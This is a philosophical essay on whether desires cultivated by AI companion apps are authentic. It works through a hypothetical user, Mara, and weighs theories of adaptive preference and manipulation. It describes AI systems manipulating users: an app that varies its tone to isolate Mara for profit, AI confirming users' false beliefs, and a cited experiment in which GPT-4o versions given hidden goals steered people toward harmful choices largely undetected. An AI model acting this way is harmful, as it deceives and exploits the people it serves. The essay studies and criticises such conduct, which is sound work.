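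To run the test, someone would have to show Mara the record of the six o'clock messages and see how she reacts, or predict her reaction. If she is furious to learn why the app went quiet whenever she mentioned a friend, the desire isn't hers. If she doesn't mind, because she was tired of going out and thinks she would have ended up at home even without the messages, the desire counts as her own. Either way, Mara judges for herself, knowing more than she does now. The test also handles harmless influence well. A student who discovers that her AI tutor's praise made her love Portuguese will probably be amused, so that desire would count as hers too.

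Paul Benson objects that people may accept a bad influence even when they see it clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how he applies this to the university student who feels worthless without "the right look". She has absorbed the fashion industry's norms so deeply that she wouldn't have resisted them even if she had seen it happening, so her desire passes the test. Mara might likewise read the record of the messages as proof of how much the app cared.

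A desire's origin may also differ from what keeps it going. Mele notes that Christman's third condition applies only to reflection on how the desire developed, but Christman wrote to him that he wanted people to be minimally rational about the desire in the present too. Mara's interest in the app, for example, may have started innocently, with curiosity on a lonely evening, and the app may have begun to steer her only when that curiosity would otherwise have worn off.

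### Influence that has to stay hidden

For Colburn, autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. A person decides for herself that something is valuable if she meets two conditions. She must be disposed to judge it valuable if she reflects on it, even if she never does. A scientist who could have been a pianist can meet this condition without having compared the two careers. The person's reflection must also be independent, meaning free from factors that would undermine the claim that she is deciding for herself.

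Colburn calls one such factor covert influence. An influence is covert if it can explain the person's commitment only if it is hidden from her. In an example he takes from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. The audience then want ice cream in the interval, and think they want it because it is nice. If someone tells them about the pictures, they may lose the desire, find it an annoying craving, or think of other reasons to keep it, but the pictures alone no longer explain what they want.

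An influence that a person merely hasn't noticed isn't covert in Colburn's sense. People get hungry without planning to, and they still get hungry when they understand why. This distinction lets Colburn explain the difference between adaptation and character planning, which Elster had struggled to define. The fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he knows he thinks so only because they are out of reach. A character planner, by contrast, knows throughout that she is trying to change what she wants.

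Applying this test to Mara requires knowing how the app influenced her and whether that influence would still have worked if she had known about it. The messages would probably have lost much of their effect if the app had added, "I'm being cool tonight because you mentioned a friend." If so, her preference isn't independent, even if she would be touched to learn what the app was doing. The test seems to respect her because it faults what the app did, not her intelligence or her taste in company.

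A company could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of its new users exactly how the app varies its tone, then checking whether the tone still changes what they want. If the effect disappeared among those users, it had depended on concealment. If it persisted, the influence wasn't covert, but it could still be manipulative. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, hold that people can be manipulated by methods they know about and understand. A companion that begs Mara not to log off may succeed even if she knows that a designer chose the words.

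In 2011 Colburn claimed only that a person isn't independent if the influence on her is covert, so she could also lose independence in other ways. *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015) holds that a preference is authentic if and only if it has no covert explanation. On that stronger view, a desire that the app produced by begging openly would be authentic, which looks like wrongful certification.

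Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn hasn't shown anything wrong with covertly formed preferences. He thinks Colburn confuses the causes of a preference with the reasons that justify it. Someone may want ice cream because of the hidden pictures and also have a good reason to eat some. Bruckner considers adding a condition that the person would repudiate the preference, and he thinks reflection should cover both what she prefers and how she came to prefer it. That condition would make Colburn's test much more like Christman's, and Mara's reaction to the record would matter again.

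### What she would want if fully informed

Other philosophers consider what a person would want if she had all the relevant information and no psychological disorder, rather than what she wants now. In Mara's case, the information would include how her friends feel about her absence, how the company makes money, and Kirk and colleagues' finding that people can want a friendly AI more while liking it less. If she saw that she expects to enjoy these evenings more than she does, she might go back to her friends. This approach seems to respect her because it corrects her factual beliefs without changing her values.

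Superson objects to such tests because a fully informed woman could still want to be subservient, and the same problem arises with Mara. In week one she prefers her friends, and in week ten she prefers the app. Her preferences could still differ if she had all the facts both times, because the difference needn't come from a factual mistake. The verdict therefore depends on whether the Mara of week one or week ten is given the facts, and the test has no rule for choosing between them.

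### When the app shapes the reflection

A system that can shape a person's desires can also shape the reflection meant to check them, as the hypnotist does in the standard objection to procedural accounts. Adding a third level of desire to Frankfurt's two doesn't help, because the third would need checking too.

An app could do this without hypnosis. Over six months it might tell Mara many times that she is an introvert, that her friends drain her, and that looking after herself means saying no to people. She would then use these ideas when anyone asked her to reflect on her evenings. She would be sincere, and might explain her preference better than most people explain theirs.

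In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) describe an account on which someone who has been rationally persuaded understands why her beliefs changed and endorses the new ones, while someone who has been manipulated feels "played". They add that people react in these ways only if they notice a change.

The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that people often don't notice AI's influence on them. Some users adopted false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of them still held these beliefs and expressed no regret. But many users who sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted regretted it immediately and said the messages didn't sound like them.

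A possible explanation is that a bad message conflicts with values the sender still holds, so she can see the mistake when she reflects. Someone who has come to believe her neighbours are spying on her will reflect with that belief in mind, and may take each new noise next door as confirmation. But some of the contrast comes from the method, because the researchers often relied on regret to detect harmful actions. The descriptions are also AI-written summaries of about 50 cases each.

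The persistence of the false beliefs doesn't depend on that contrast. These users formed badly mistaken beliefs with an AI's help and mostly showed no regret, at least within the same conversation. So if Mara has no regrets, that is weak evidence that her desire is her own. It may be weaker evidence for a desire than for a belief, because facts can contradict a false belief about the neighbours, but there may be no comparable fact to contradict a preference for quiet evenings.

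Frankfurt's test is the most vulnerable to this objection, because if an app shaped both Mara's desire and her approval of it, the desire would always pass. An informed-desire test does little better if the app has changed how much she cares about the facts. Christman's second condition gives some protection, since it rules out reflection that the app has inhibited, though someone still has to recognise that this has happened. Colburn's original test is the hardest to evade, because hypnosis is still covert even if its victim approves of the result. Christman's and Colburn's tests protect Mara because they rely partly on evidence about the past, such as which messages the app sent, and the app can't alter that evidence by changing how she feels about it.

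### Who knows the history?

No one knows everything about how Mara's desire arose. She knows that her closest friend stopped ringing in March, and that looking after her parent has left her too tired to go out. The company can look up what the app sent and whether its tone varied with her plans. If it gave her those records, she could combine them with what she already knows, although the company would be giving a customer evidence against itself. Even then, neither she nor the company would know what she would have wanted without the app, because she can't live those six months again without it.

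Even a complete record of how a desire was formed would not settle which histories are bad. The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026) describes this problem for consent based on deformed desires. If the preference is genuine and what the person prefers is not troubling, the fault must lie in the preference's history. But outside influence alone can't be the fault, since it affects every preference.

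Khader replies that ordinary socialisation would also fail strict historical tests. The boy in her example, who has learned that he should earn an income because he is a boy, probably learned this through praise and teasing that he hardly noticed. The lesson might have influenced him less if he had seen how it worked. By Colburn's standard, his ambition could then be as suspect as Mara's evenings. If officials applied the standard only to people whose choices already worried them, they would single out the same groups as before, but if they applied it to everybody, they would discount much of what people want.

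The boy is more likely to pass Christman's test, since he may well feel no alienation from his ambition when he learns where it came from. But the student who needs "the right look" passes for the same reason. It is hard to see how a historical test could fail her and pass him without a view about which norms are harmful, and procedural theorists wanted to avoid relying on one.

Most desires have partly hidden causes. This is a good reason not to overrule Mara just because the origin of her desire is unclear. It is a much weaker defence of the company, because hidden causes aren't all acceptable just because they are common, just as the ordinary vagueness of memory doesn't excuse lying about the past.

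### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin would ask users which changes in themselves they would welcome. They discuss recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. Some remedies reward a recommender when users' preferences shift much as they would have naturally. Ashton and Franklin object to these remedies because people welcome some of the shifts a recommender causes, and studying causes alone can't show which ones.

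Their solution relies on meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. A person who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't has a "guilty pleasure". People also have preferences about what they will like in future. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. People also care how they change, and they generally welcome change that comes from knowledge or experience they have sought, but not change that comes from manipulation.

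Asking whether the person endorses a desire helps distinguish the companion app from the running club, which scored the same in the ten-week example even though only the app seemed sinister. At the start, Mara might have wished that she enjoyed running, but she is unlikely to have wished that she cared less about her friends. If somebody had recorded her wishes before the influence began, the two cases would look quite different.

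In practice, a recommender would predict how an item might change someone's preferences and ask for her consent before showing it. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's contents in advance. The system could also show users the preferences it has inferred. If it had inferred from someone's recent viewing that she loved 1970s musicals and she disagreed, it could treat that viewing as an anomaly.

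A companion app could do a modest version of this now. On Mara's first day, it could tell her that a month of friendly conversation can make people want more AI companionship, and ask whether she would mind if that happened to her. It couldn't tell her how she in particular would change. In their short proposal, Ashton and Franklin didn't test whether people read such warnings or can answer such questions sensibly.

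They concede that a recommender could get round their safeguard by first changing the user's meta-preferences, after which it would have permission to change the rest. They don't know how easy this would be, but they expect meta-preferences to be fairly stable. In their example, a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy. A companion app seems better placed than a restaurant to change that kind of wish, because it can talk to Mara every evening about the sort of person she is.

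Meta-preferences can also change for good reasons. Ashton and Franklin mention that a chronic illness may transform them, and so might caring for a sick parent. It would be unfair to hold Mara forever to what she said on the day she downloaded the app. But if she revises her answers while talking with the app, it can influence how she revises them. She would do better to revise them somewhere else, with her original answers in front of her.

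### Reflection in Claude's constitution

The AI developer Anthropic applies a test of this kind in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, but acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it.

This standard is sensible for most everyday requests. Someone who needs a letter translated by noon doesn't want a language lesson, and she would say so if asked. The standard is also stricter than a satisfaction rating, because a person can enjoy a conversation and still wish she relied on such conversations less.

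This test is harder to apply if Mara's companion is Claude. The word "would" means that she needn't actually reflect, so someone has to decide whose reflection counts and when it takes place.

| Who reflects | When | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | Before she starts | She doesn't yet know what these evenings are like or how much she will need them |
| Mara | After six months, while talking to Claude | Claude may have shaped the ideas she reflects with, and is taking part in the reflection |
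| Mara | After a month away | She loses her company for a month, and may still see her life in terms she learned from Claude |
| Claude, on her behalf | During any conversation | It can only predict her answer, and the company that trained it earns money from her reliance |

If Claude accepts what Mara says after six months, the standard amounts to deference. If Claude decides that the real Mara would disapprove, it is diagnosing her desires from outside while claiming to speak for her. The feminist critics' warnings about outsiders apply here, and Claude knows only what she has told it about her life.

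A month away is the most informative of these, and resembles Elster's idea of sending the farm worker back to the country. It works only if Mara spends some of the month with other people, because a month alone in a strange city would only confirm that she is lonely without Claude. Even a good month may be too short, since Sharma and colleagues say that people can lose themselves in a relationship and recognise it only years later. It would be paternalistic to force the break on her for her own good, but not to suggest it.

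Claude could give more weight to what Mara said before she relied on it, and to what she says after a break, than to what she says in between. If she approved at the start and still approves after a month of seeing her friends, anyone who wants to set her desire aside will need a better reason than its history. If the two answers conflict, the later one may come from what she has learned about herself or from what Claude has taught her to think, and she may not be able to tell which by reflecting further.

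## Judging a desire by whether it harms the person

A doctor whose patient has stopped eating will worry without first settling whether the loss of appetite is authentic. One could likewise ask whether Mara's evenings with the app are bad for her, leaving aside whether her desire for them is her own. If they are, someone may have a reason to step in, and can do so without telling her that her desire isn't really hers.

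Judging a desire by whether it harms the person requires a view about what harms people regardless of what they want. That makes the approach a form of perfectionism, the view that some ways of living are better for people whether or not they want them. Philosophers who judge desires this way usually describe only a basic minimum, not an ideal life.

### Protecting the option, not its use

Nussbaum's minimum is her list of ten central capabilities, which *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) applies to AI. People should be able to live a life of normal length, be healthy, be safe from assault, use their senses and imagination, form emotional attachments, plan their own lives, belong with other people, live alongside other species, play, and have some control over their surroundings. For Mara, the capability most obviously at risk is belonging with other people, which Nussbaum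 calls affiliation.

A capability is a real opportunity to do something, while a "functioning" is actually doing it. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, explains the difference with Nussbaum's example of someone whose religion requires strenuous fasting. She may go without adequate food, but she could eat, so she has the capability. Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that governments owe people the capability and should leave the functioning to them.

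The opportunity has to be more than a right on paper. A girl has no real opportunity to go to school if the school is too far away or the teachers rarely turn up. Capability also has an internal part, since a book is no use to a child who hasn't learned to read.

On this view, it matters whether Mara could see her friends, not whether she does. If they live nearby and keep inviting her, she has the capability and nobody should make her use it. This protects her from people who would overrule her, but not much from the app, which can leave all her options open and change only which one she wants. The list would show a problem only after she had lost the option it was supposed to protect, either because her friends had given up on her or because two years with a companion that never needs anything had left her unable to sit through a friend's bad week.

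In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum also admits that the list relies on a normative idea of choice. This idea stresses critical reasoning in a way that doesn't match how many people live. If only carefully reasoned choices counted, Mara's habit of opening the app after dinner might not count as a choice, and neither would most people's habits.

### Two kinds of respect

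A state can leave Mara free to act without taking her seriously. Terlazzo distinguishes between letting people live by their own convictions, which she calls primary recognition respect, and treating them as authorities on their own good, which she calls secondary recognition respect. Nussbaum's emphasis on capability secures primary respect. But a state that adopts her list of capabilities as an account of what makes a life fully human implies that anyone who disagrees has misunderstood her own life, even if the state never forces her to do anything.

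Terlazzo doesn't object to laws merely because some citizens dislike them. Citizens can obey the US Constitution's rule that each state gets two senators without accepting any claim about what is valuable. The Declaration of Independence, by contrast, asserts a moral truth, and so divides citizens into those who see it and those who don't. Nussbaum later presented her list as something that people with different views of the good life could endorse for political purposes. Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's treatment of adaptive preferences didn't change to match, and still depends on a view about which lives are fully human.

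Terlazzo's complaint is only about states, and individuals may think their neighbours are wrong about the good life. An AI company is somewhere between a state and an individual. Mara can delete an app more easily than she can leave a country, but AI systems reach far more people than a neighbour does. More than a billion people use them each month, according to *Positive Alignment*. A companion that told all its users that a life without human friends is incomplete would come close to doing what Terlazzo objects to.

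Terlazzo's own definition of adaptive preferences, which sets requirements only for a person's options, is meant to show both kinds of respect. If someone had valuable alternatives, thought about them and kept her preference, it isn't adaptive, even if others think little of it. So by this definition, if Mara has friends nearby and has seriously considered spending her evenings with them but still prefers the app, her preference isn't adaptive.

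The weakness is again that the app can work without removing any options. Terlazzo could reply that Mara hasn't properly considered her friends if the app has taught her to see them as draining. But finding out whether that happened would require examining how she reflected and what influenced her, which judging by harm was supposed to avoid.

### Khader's definition

Khader accepts perfectionism more openly than Nussbaum's later work does, but tries to remove the insult. Ann Cudd's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out the definition from Khader's 2011 book. A preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

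1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. It formed in conditions that don't support basic flourishing.
3. We believe that she might change it if she examined it critically and experienced better conditions.

The second condition doesn't require that bad conditions caused the preference, because Khader didn't want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances. In 2012 she went further and described an adaptive preference as causally related to the oppression in which it formed. One sign of this link is that the preference would disappear if the person had better conditions or knew more.

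None of the conditions refers to autonomy, which fits Khader's attack on theories that make autonomy depend on good social circumstances. She also drops Elster's requirement that adaptation be irrational and unconscious, so a woman can form an adaptive preference knowingly and for good reasons. Khader thinks people with adaptive preferences fail to want what is good for them only in some parts of their lives, rather than generally feeling that they deserve little. A woman who always eats last might still fight hard for her daughter's schooling, and someone who wanted to help her could build on that.

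Cudd objects that Khader draws a conclusion about what people are like from premises about how to treat them. Telling a woman that her preference isn't autonomous may be disrespectful or useless, but that doesn't make the preference autonomous. The objection seems right, but it only slightly weakens the case for judging desires by harm, because someone can judge Mara's preference that way without deciding whether it is autonomous.

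What follows from a suspicion also differs from what the critics of diagnosis feared. Khader calls her approach deliberative perfectionism. An institution starts with a deliberately vague idea of flourishing, then works out with the people concerned what it means in their lives and what would have to change. The suspicion begins this joint inquiry and doesn't authorise anyone to overrule them. Khader describes three mistakes that the inquiry should catch:

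- **Treating a structural problem as a psychological one.** Someone who makes the best of bad options may seem to want what she has settled for.
- **Overlooking forced trade-offs.** A woman who risks HIV by not insisting on a condom may be protecting her income and her physical safety from an angry husband.
- **Mistaking difference for deprivation.** An outsider may not recognise an unfamiliar way of flourishing.

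Khader admits that her theory has trouble with people who still don't want to flourish after discussion. The institution must then either leave them alone or impose its own view, and more discussion won't help it choose. Terlazzo, who otherwise admires Khader's account, thinks its perfectionism undermines it.

The third condition raises a further problem because it protects a hermit who would still want solitude in the best of conditions. Protecting her seems right, but if solitude is bad for her, a theory concerned only with harm has no obvious reason to make an exception. The natural reason is that she really wants solitude, which is a claim about authenticity. Khader could reply that there is no point in trying to change a desire that won't change, but this would treat the hermit as a lost cause, while most people would think her wishes deserve respect.

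### Two versions of Mara

Suppose after six months Mara sees nobody except her parent. She has stopped answering messages, and she cancelled her sister's last two visits. Her preference for the app now threatens her basic flourishing on almost any account. It formed while she was tired, new to the city and caring for someone, and more help and company might well change it. By Khader's definition, we have good reason to suspect that this is an adaptive preference, without having to trace where it came from.

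The inquiry might find that Mara can't leave her parent alone after dark. She might then need a paid carer two evenings a week more than a new attitude, and a company that simply limited her use of the app would take away companionship without giving her any way to find more. How to conduct such an inquiry when an AI is one of the parties is a separate problem, but the inquiry would at least have to allow for this answer.

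London and Heidari give conditions for acting against someone's apparent wishes. In their example, which resembles Mill's damaged bridge, a man absent-mindedly boards the wrong train and a friend pulls him off. Such paternalism is justified only if the person intervening knows what the other person would choose on reflection, the other person lacks a relevant fact and can't be told it in time, and the intervention is less bad for them than the mistake would be.

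A companion app will rarely meet the third condition, because it almost always has time to tell Mara what it thinks she is missing. It would also struggle to meet the first, since it knows only what she has typed into it about her life. So even strong evidence of harm usually supports talking to her rather than overruling her.

Suppose instead that Mara has made a few friends in the city and has dinner with them every Saturday. She sleeps well and copes with her parent's illness. On the other six evenings she talks to the app, because it sends her a warm message at six o'clock every day, which its developers found kept people subscribed. Without those messages she would have joined a choir. Her preference is an AI-cultivated desire, and the company profits from it, but her life is well above any plausible minimum. Khader's first condition isn't met, so the inquiry doesn't begin.

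One could set a standard higher than a basic minimum and ask whether the choir would have been better for Mara. But above that minimum, it is hard to say what is better for someone without consulting her preferences, and the app has changed Mara's. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person when judged from one time in her life and unobjectionable when judged from another, because some experiences transform people. As in the ten-week example, missing the choir is a loss by Mara's first desires but may not be by her later ones.

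Another way to account for this case is to count being used as a harm. London and Heidari describe exploitation as steering someone for one's own material gain without regard to her life plan. Following Nussbaum, they hold that affiliation includes being treated as an equal and not as an instrument. By that standard, the company has pushed Mara below the minimum even though she has dinner with friends every week. Many people would want that verdict, but reaching it this way changes what the minimum measures. The complaint is now about how the company behaved, and one could make it without any list of what people need.

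### Does an app count as a bad condition?

Khader wrote mainly about poverty and oppression in the global South. Cudd thinks Khader's arguments should apply equally to other kinds of oppression and deprivation, but an app that costs twenty dollars a month isn't obviously a form of either. Whether the second condition covers the app depends on how one reads "conditions".

On a narrow reading, the word means deprivation, such as poverty or isolation. Mara's move and her work as a carer might then count as deprivation, and the app would matter only because it took advantage of them. But a well-off user with plenty of friends would not have an adaptive preference if the app gradually drew her away from all of them, however badly she ended up.

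On a broad reading, a bad condition is anything in someone's surroundings that makes it harder for her to flourish, so a product built to keep her at home would qualify. The second requirement then risks adding almost nothing to the first, because whenever someone had a harmful desire, an observer could point to whatever encouraged it and call that a bad condition.

The broad reading suits AI better, provided there is evidence about the product independent of the user's own misfortune, such as a trial comparing people who had the app with people who didn't. If the app tended to isolate its users, it would be a bad condition for Mara even before anyone knew how she was doing.

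A more awkward consequence of the later, causal version of the definition is that a lasting attachment looks less adaptive than a fragile one, because a sign of adaptation is that the preference would disappear in better conditions. Mara might drop a clumsy app once a friend moved in next door, but a very effective one might have changed her so thoroughly that she would still choose it with ten friends on her street. Someone applying the test could then mistake the app's effect for her own settled preference. Khader's earlier wording has a similar weakness, because its third condition depends on whether people believe she might change.

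Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, would question the need for the second condition. He takes no position on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. Suppose Mara's neighbour also sees nobody, and has lived that way since long before companion apps existed. If isolation damages basic flourishing, it damages the neighbour's as well as Mara's. If it doesn't, the app's part in Mara's isolation can't make it harmful.

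This is a strong argument about what makes a desire bad for someone, but a desire's history can still matter to what other people should do about it. If the app drew Mara into isolation, changing the app may help her and will help the next user, but the same isn't true for the neighbour. The history also affects who owes Mara something. So a defender of Khader could agree with Dorsey that harm comes only from the first condition, and still use the second to decide where to look for a remedy.

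### Choices, beliefs, desires and values

The word "preference" covers several things, and Cudd complains that Khader doesn't separate choices from preferences carefully enough. When someone chooses sensibly among bad options, Khader would change only the options. Cudd wonders why anyone would then call the preference adaptive, since nothing is wrong with it. London and Heidari draw another useful line, between a person's considered values about how her life should go and the passing preferences that she often acts on. Mara might be staying in every night for any of these reasons:

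| What keeps her in | Mara's situation | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| A constrained choice | She would rather go out but can't leave her parent | A carer two evenings a week |
| A false belief | She thinks her friends find her dull | Hearing from her friends |
| A desire she doesn't value | She cares more about her friends but craves the app every evening | A limit that she sets herself |
| A changed value | She no longer thinks that friendship matters much | Time with other people, and perhaps argument |

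Someone who treats all four as distorted desires will often choose the wrong remedy. The third is the easiest to reconcile with respect for Mara. London and Heidari give the example of someone who knows he sends emails he regrets when drunk, and installs software beforehand to stop himself. Mara could similarly ask the app to close at nine, and it would be following her instructions by closing.

Trying to change her values is likely to do her the most harm, because she uses them to judge everything else, including whether a change has been good for her. If a counsellor or a chatbot convinced her that the last six months were empty, she might lose the comfort of those evenings well before she had anything to replace it. If the attempt only half succeeded, she could end up ashamed of the app but still attached to it. Khader objects to treating adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy partly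 because doing so can lead people to encourage the oppressed to abandon their existing values.

But the app may have changed those values, and a rule against trying to change them would then preserve the app's influence. It is safer to start with the other three. If Mara gets help with her parent and hears from her friends, her values may change without anyone trying to change them. If they don't, there is somewhat more reason to think they are settled, though the app's influence could also have lasted.

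### Who sets the threshold?

A minimum needs a cut-off, and London and Heidari's model shows how much depends on it. They represent each way of living that is open to a person as b. A function r scores b on each basic capability, and θ gives the lowest acceptable scores. Her "real freedom", Q*, is the set of available lives that reach the threshold on every capability:

Q* = {b available to her : r(b) ≥ θ}

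Their first condition for a permissible interaction is that it must not leave Q* empty. The following example considers only affiliation and uses invented scores. When Mara downloaded the app, she could have seen friends three evenings a week, which scores 7. After months of cancelled plans, they invite her only on Saturdays, which scores 4. Never seeing them scores 1.

Whether the app's effect on Mara is acceptable or seriously wrong depends on the threshold someone chooses. If the threshold is 3, the app passes because Mara can still live above it by accepting the Saturday invitations, even if she never does. If the threshold is 5, no life still open to her reaches it, and the app has violated what London and Heidari regard as a basic entitlement.

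London and Heidari treat the threshold as a universal minimum that varies only with a person's characteristics, such as a severe disability. They don't give values for it or say who should set them. They also say they don't intend software to check compliance with the model automatically.

The second condition requires that, after the interaction, a person still has lives open to her that are at least as good, by her own considered values, as the best ones she had before. The drop from three evenings to one could violate this condition even with the lower threshold, if Mara valued those evenings highly. But the model holds her values fixed and leaves changes in them to later work. An app that kept all her invitations coming and changed only how much she valued them would pass both conditions, as long as it didn't violate them in some other way.

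The threshold matters even more for *Positive Alignment*, which is about AI systems that would actively promote flourishing. Its authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity. The paper says a system can reasonably start from values that recur in many cultures, including the ability to form relationships, but acknowledges that people interpret these values very differently. People who agree that relationships matter may still disagree about whether one dinner a week is enough. The paper leaves open who should decide these questions, but argues that any central definition of the good life will end in paternalism or authoritarianism.

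It suggests spreading the decision among many groups instead. Developers could offer a basic model, and other organisations could supply standards for it. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and Mara could pick a companion that is strict or relaxed about isolation. This avoids imposing one company's idea of flourishing on everyone. But if she chooses after six months with the app, she may well prefer a package that doesn't interfere with how she spends her evenings. Sellers would also have a reason to set undemanding standards, since a customer who finds a companion intrusive can switch to another.

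The paper's other main suggestion is public consultation, which companies have tried. About a thousand people, chosen to reflect the population, helped draft principles for training one of Anthropic's models. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its published rules for its models where the public disagreed with them. But OpenAI kept the final say, and it rejected some proposals, including one to allow erotica, because of risks it may have judged correctly.

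A company might set the threshold low because it earns more when Mara stays in, or high because it fears lawsuits, and it could call either choice a judgement about her welfare. Outsiders with no stake in her subscription would be better placed to set it. If they published the threshold with their reasons, Mara could dispute it without first proving that her desires are her own.

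## Judging the influence instead of the desire

A court can set aside a contract because someone signed it under threat. It doesn't have to decide whether signing was good for her, or whether part of her wanted to sign. Someone could examine a companion app's influence on Mara in the same way, without judging her wish to spend her evenings with it. They would ask only whether the company may send her warm messages when she cancels plans and cool ones when she mentions a friend. If it may not, the company has to stop, whatever she now wants.

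People worried about paternalism have reason to favor judging the influence, because outsiders examine the company rather than Mara's mind. So do people worried about manipulation, because a company that can't steer its users has less to gain from their dependence. But the approach needs an account of which influences are wrong, since even a friend's joke influences Mara.

### Three accounts of manipulation

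Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum think manipulation is hidden influence. As Jones and Bergen summarise the view, rational persuasion relies on open argument that anyone can question, while manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. Mara's app is manipulative on this view because it exploits her loneliness and she doesn't know that its tone depends on her plans. The view is close to Colburn's idea of covert influence, but it applies to what the app did rather than to the resulting desire. It is weak against open pressure. If the company explained the changes of tone on its sign-up page, the view would give little reason to object, although a lonely user might feel the coolness just as much.

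The philosopher Robert Noggle argues instead that a manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that falls short of the manipulator's own standards for her. A man who makes his sister feel guilty, knowing that she has done nothing wrong, manipulates her even if she can see what he is doing. So a designer who knows that the app makes Mara feel bad for no good reason is manipulating her, even if the sign-up page carries a notice. A designer who sincerely believes that her friends are bad for her isn't manipulating her, even if he is wrong. To identify manipulation, an outsider would therefore need to know what the designers believed. One could use objective standards instead, but then somebody would have to decide how bad Mara ought to feel about a missed dinner, which means judging Mara's feelings again rather than the influence on them.

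Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are indifferent to reasons. They choose a method because it works and don't care whether it shows the other person any reason to comply. This fits an app whose developers keep whichever message brings the most people back. But the account may be too broad. A friend who brings a bottle of wine to cheer Mara up isn't giving her reasons either, and neither is a language tutor whose praise keeps a student going.

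The accounts give different verdicts on three versions of the app:

| Account | The company hides the changes of tone | The company discloses them | Training produced them and nobody noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Hidden, but arguably without a manipulator |
| Leading someone into a mistake | Depends on what the designers believe | Depends on what the designers believe | Not manipulation, as nobody is trying to mislead her |
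| Indifference to reasons | Manipulation | Manipulation | Arguably manipulation, since the training rewarded whatever worked |

Klenk's account is the most useful of the three for enforcing a rule, because the evidence is usually on file. A company that tests two versions of a message records which one it kept and why. If the reason was that more people renewed their subscriptions, the enforcer doesn't have to guess what the designers believed or what Mara knew. But the account is too broad to serve as a ban by itself, and would need a further condition to exempt the friend with the wine.

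### An experiment with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such influence works on real people, using 233 participants. Each participant role-played someone facing three decisions, either about purchases or about emotional problems such as a quarrel with a close friend. For each decision, the participant rated four options, talked to an AI for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One option was good and the other three were harmful. In the quarrel, the good option was to tackle the problem constructively, and the harmful ones were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

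The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version had instructions to serve the user. The manipulative version had a hidden points system, with 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for either of the other two harmful options and none for the good one. The third version had the same hidden aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

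In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative version, 41.5% with the manipulative version that had the list, and 12.8% with the neutral version. In the purchasing scenarios, they did so in about 60% of cases with both manipulative versions. The paper gives the neutral figure for purchasing as 28.3% in its results and 35.8% in its abstract, but either figure is far below 60%.

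The list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched. A regulator who banned known tactics might therefore achieve little, because a capable model with the wrong aim can find its own. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. That conclusion goes slightly too far, because the manipulative version also had information about each participant's personality traits and instructions to consider the associated weaknesses.

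Most participants didn't notice the manipulation. In the emotional scenarios, 86.4% found the manipulative version helpful, compared with 87.1% for the neutral one. Without being asked, 8.1% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the manipulative version and 2.5% in the neutral one, a difference that could be chance. People were more suspicious about purchases, where 28.9% of those who talked to the version with the list mentioned such signs. So a company can't rely on complaints to find out whether its product manipulates people, especially about their feelings.

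These figures are weaker evidence about Mara's life than they appear. The problems were hypothetical, the researchers had screened out people with mental or physical health conditions, and they measured preferences straight after one conversation, so nobody had six months to develop a new desire or get over one. The researchers also decided beforehand which options were harmful. An auditor who copied the design for a companion app would have to decide whether an evening at home is harmful, which is the judgement this approach was supposed to avoid.

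An auditor could judge an app's influence without deciding whether it harms users. She could randomly give new users either the live app or a version not designed to keep them using it, then measure how far each group's preferences moved towards whatever makes the company money. If the live app moved people much further, she would have grounds to act against the company without ranking evenings at home below evenings out or telling any user that her desire wasn't her own.

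### Penalising a system for changing people

Engineers could also build the restriction into the training, by subtracting a penalty from the real-time reward whenever people's desires move away from a baseline:

score = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − λ Σ d(θₜ, θₜ*)

The first sum is the real-time reward, which scores each step by Mara's desires at the time. θₜ* is the baseline, the desires she is supposed to have at step t, and d measures how far her actual desires are from it. λ sets how heavily that distance counts.

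In the ten-week example, Mara at first valued an evening with friends at 6 and one with the app at 3, a difference of 3 in favour of her friends. After a week of steering, the values were 2 and 9, a difference of −7. Let d be the gap between those differences, let λ be 0.3, and take Mara's first desires as the baseline. Steering then puts her 10 points from the baseline for nine weeks, so the penalty is 0.3 × 10 × 9 = 27. This lowers the score for steering from 84 to 57, below the 60 for supporting her friendships, so the system does not steer her.

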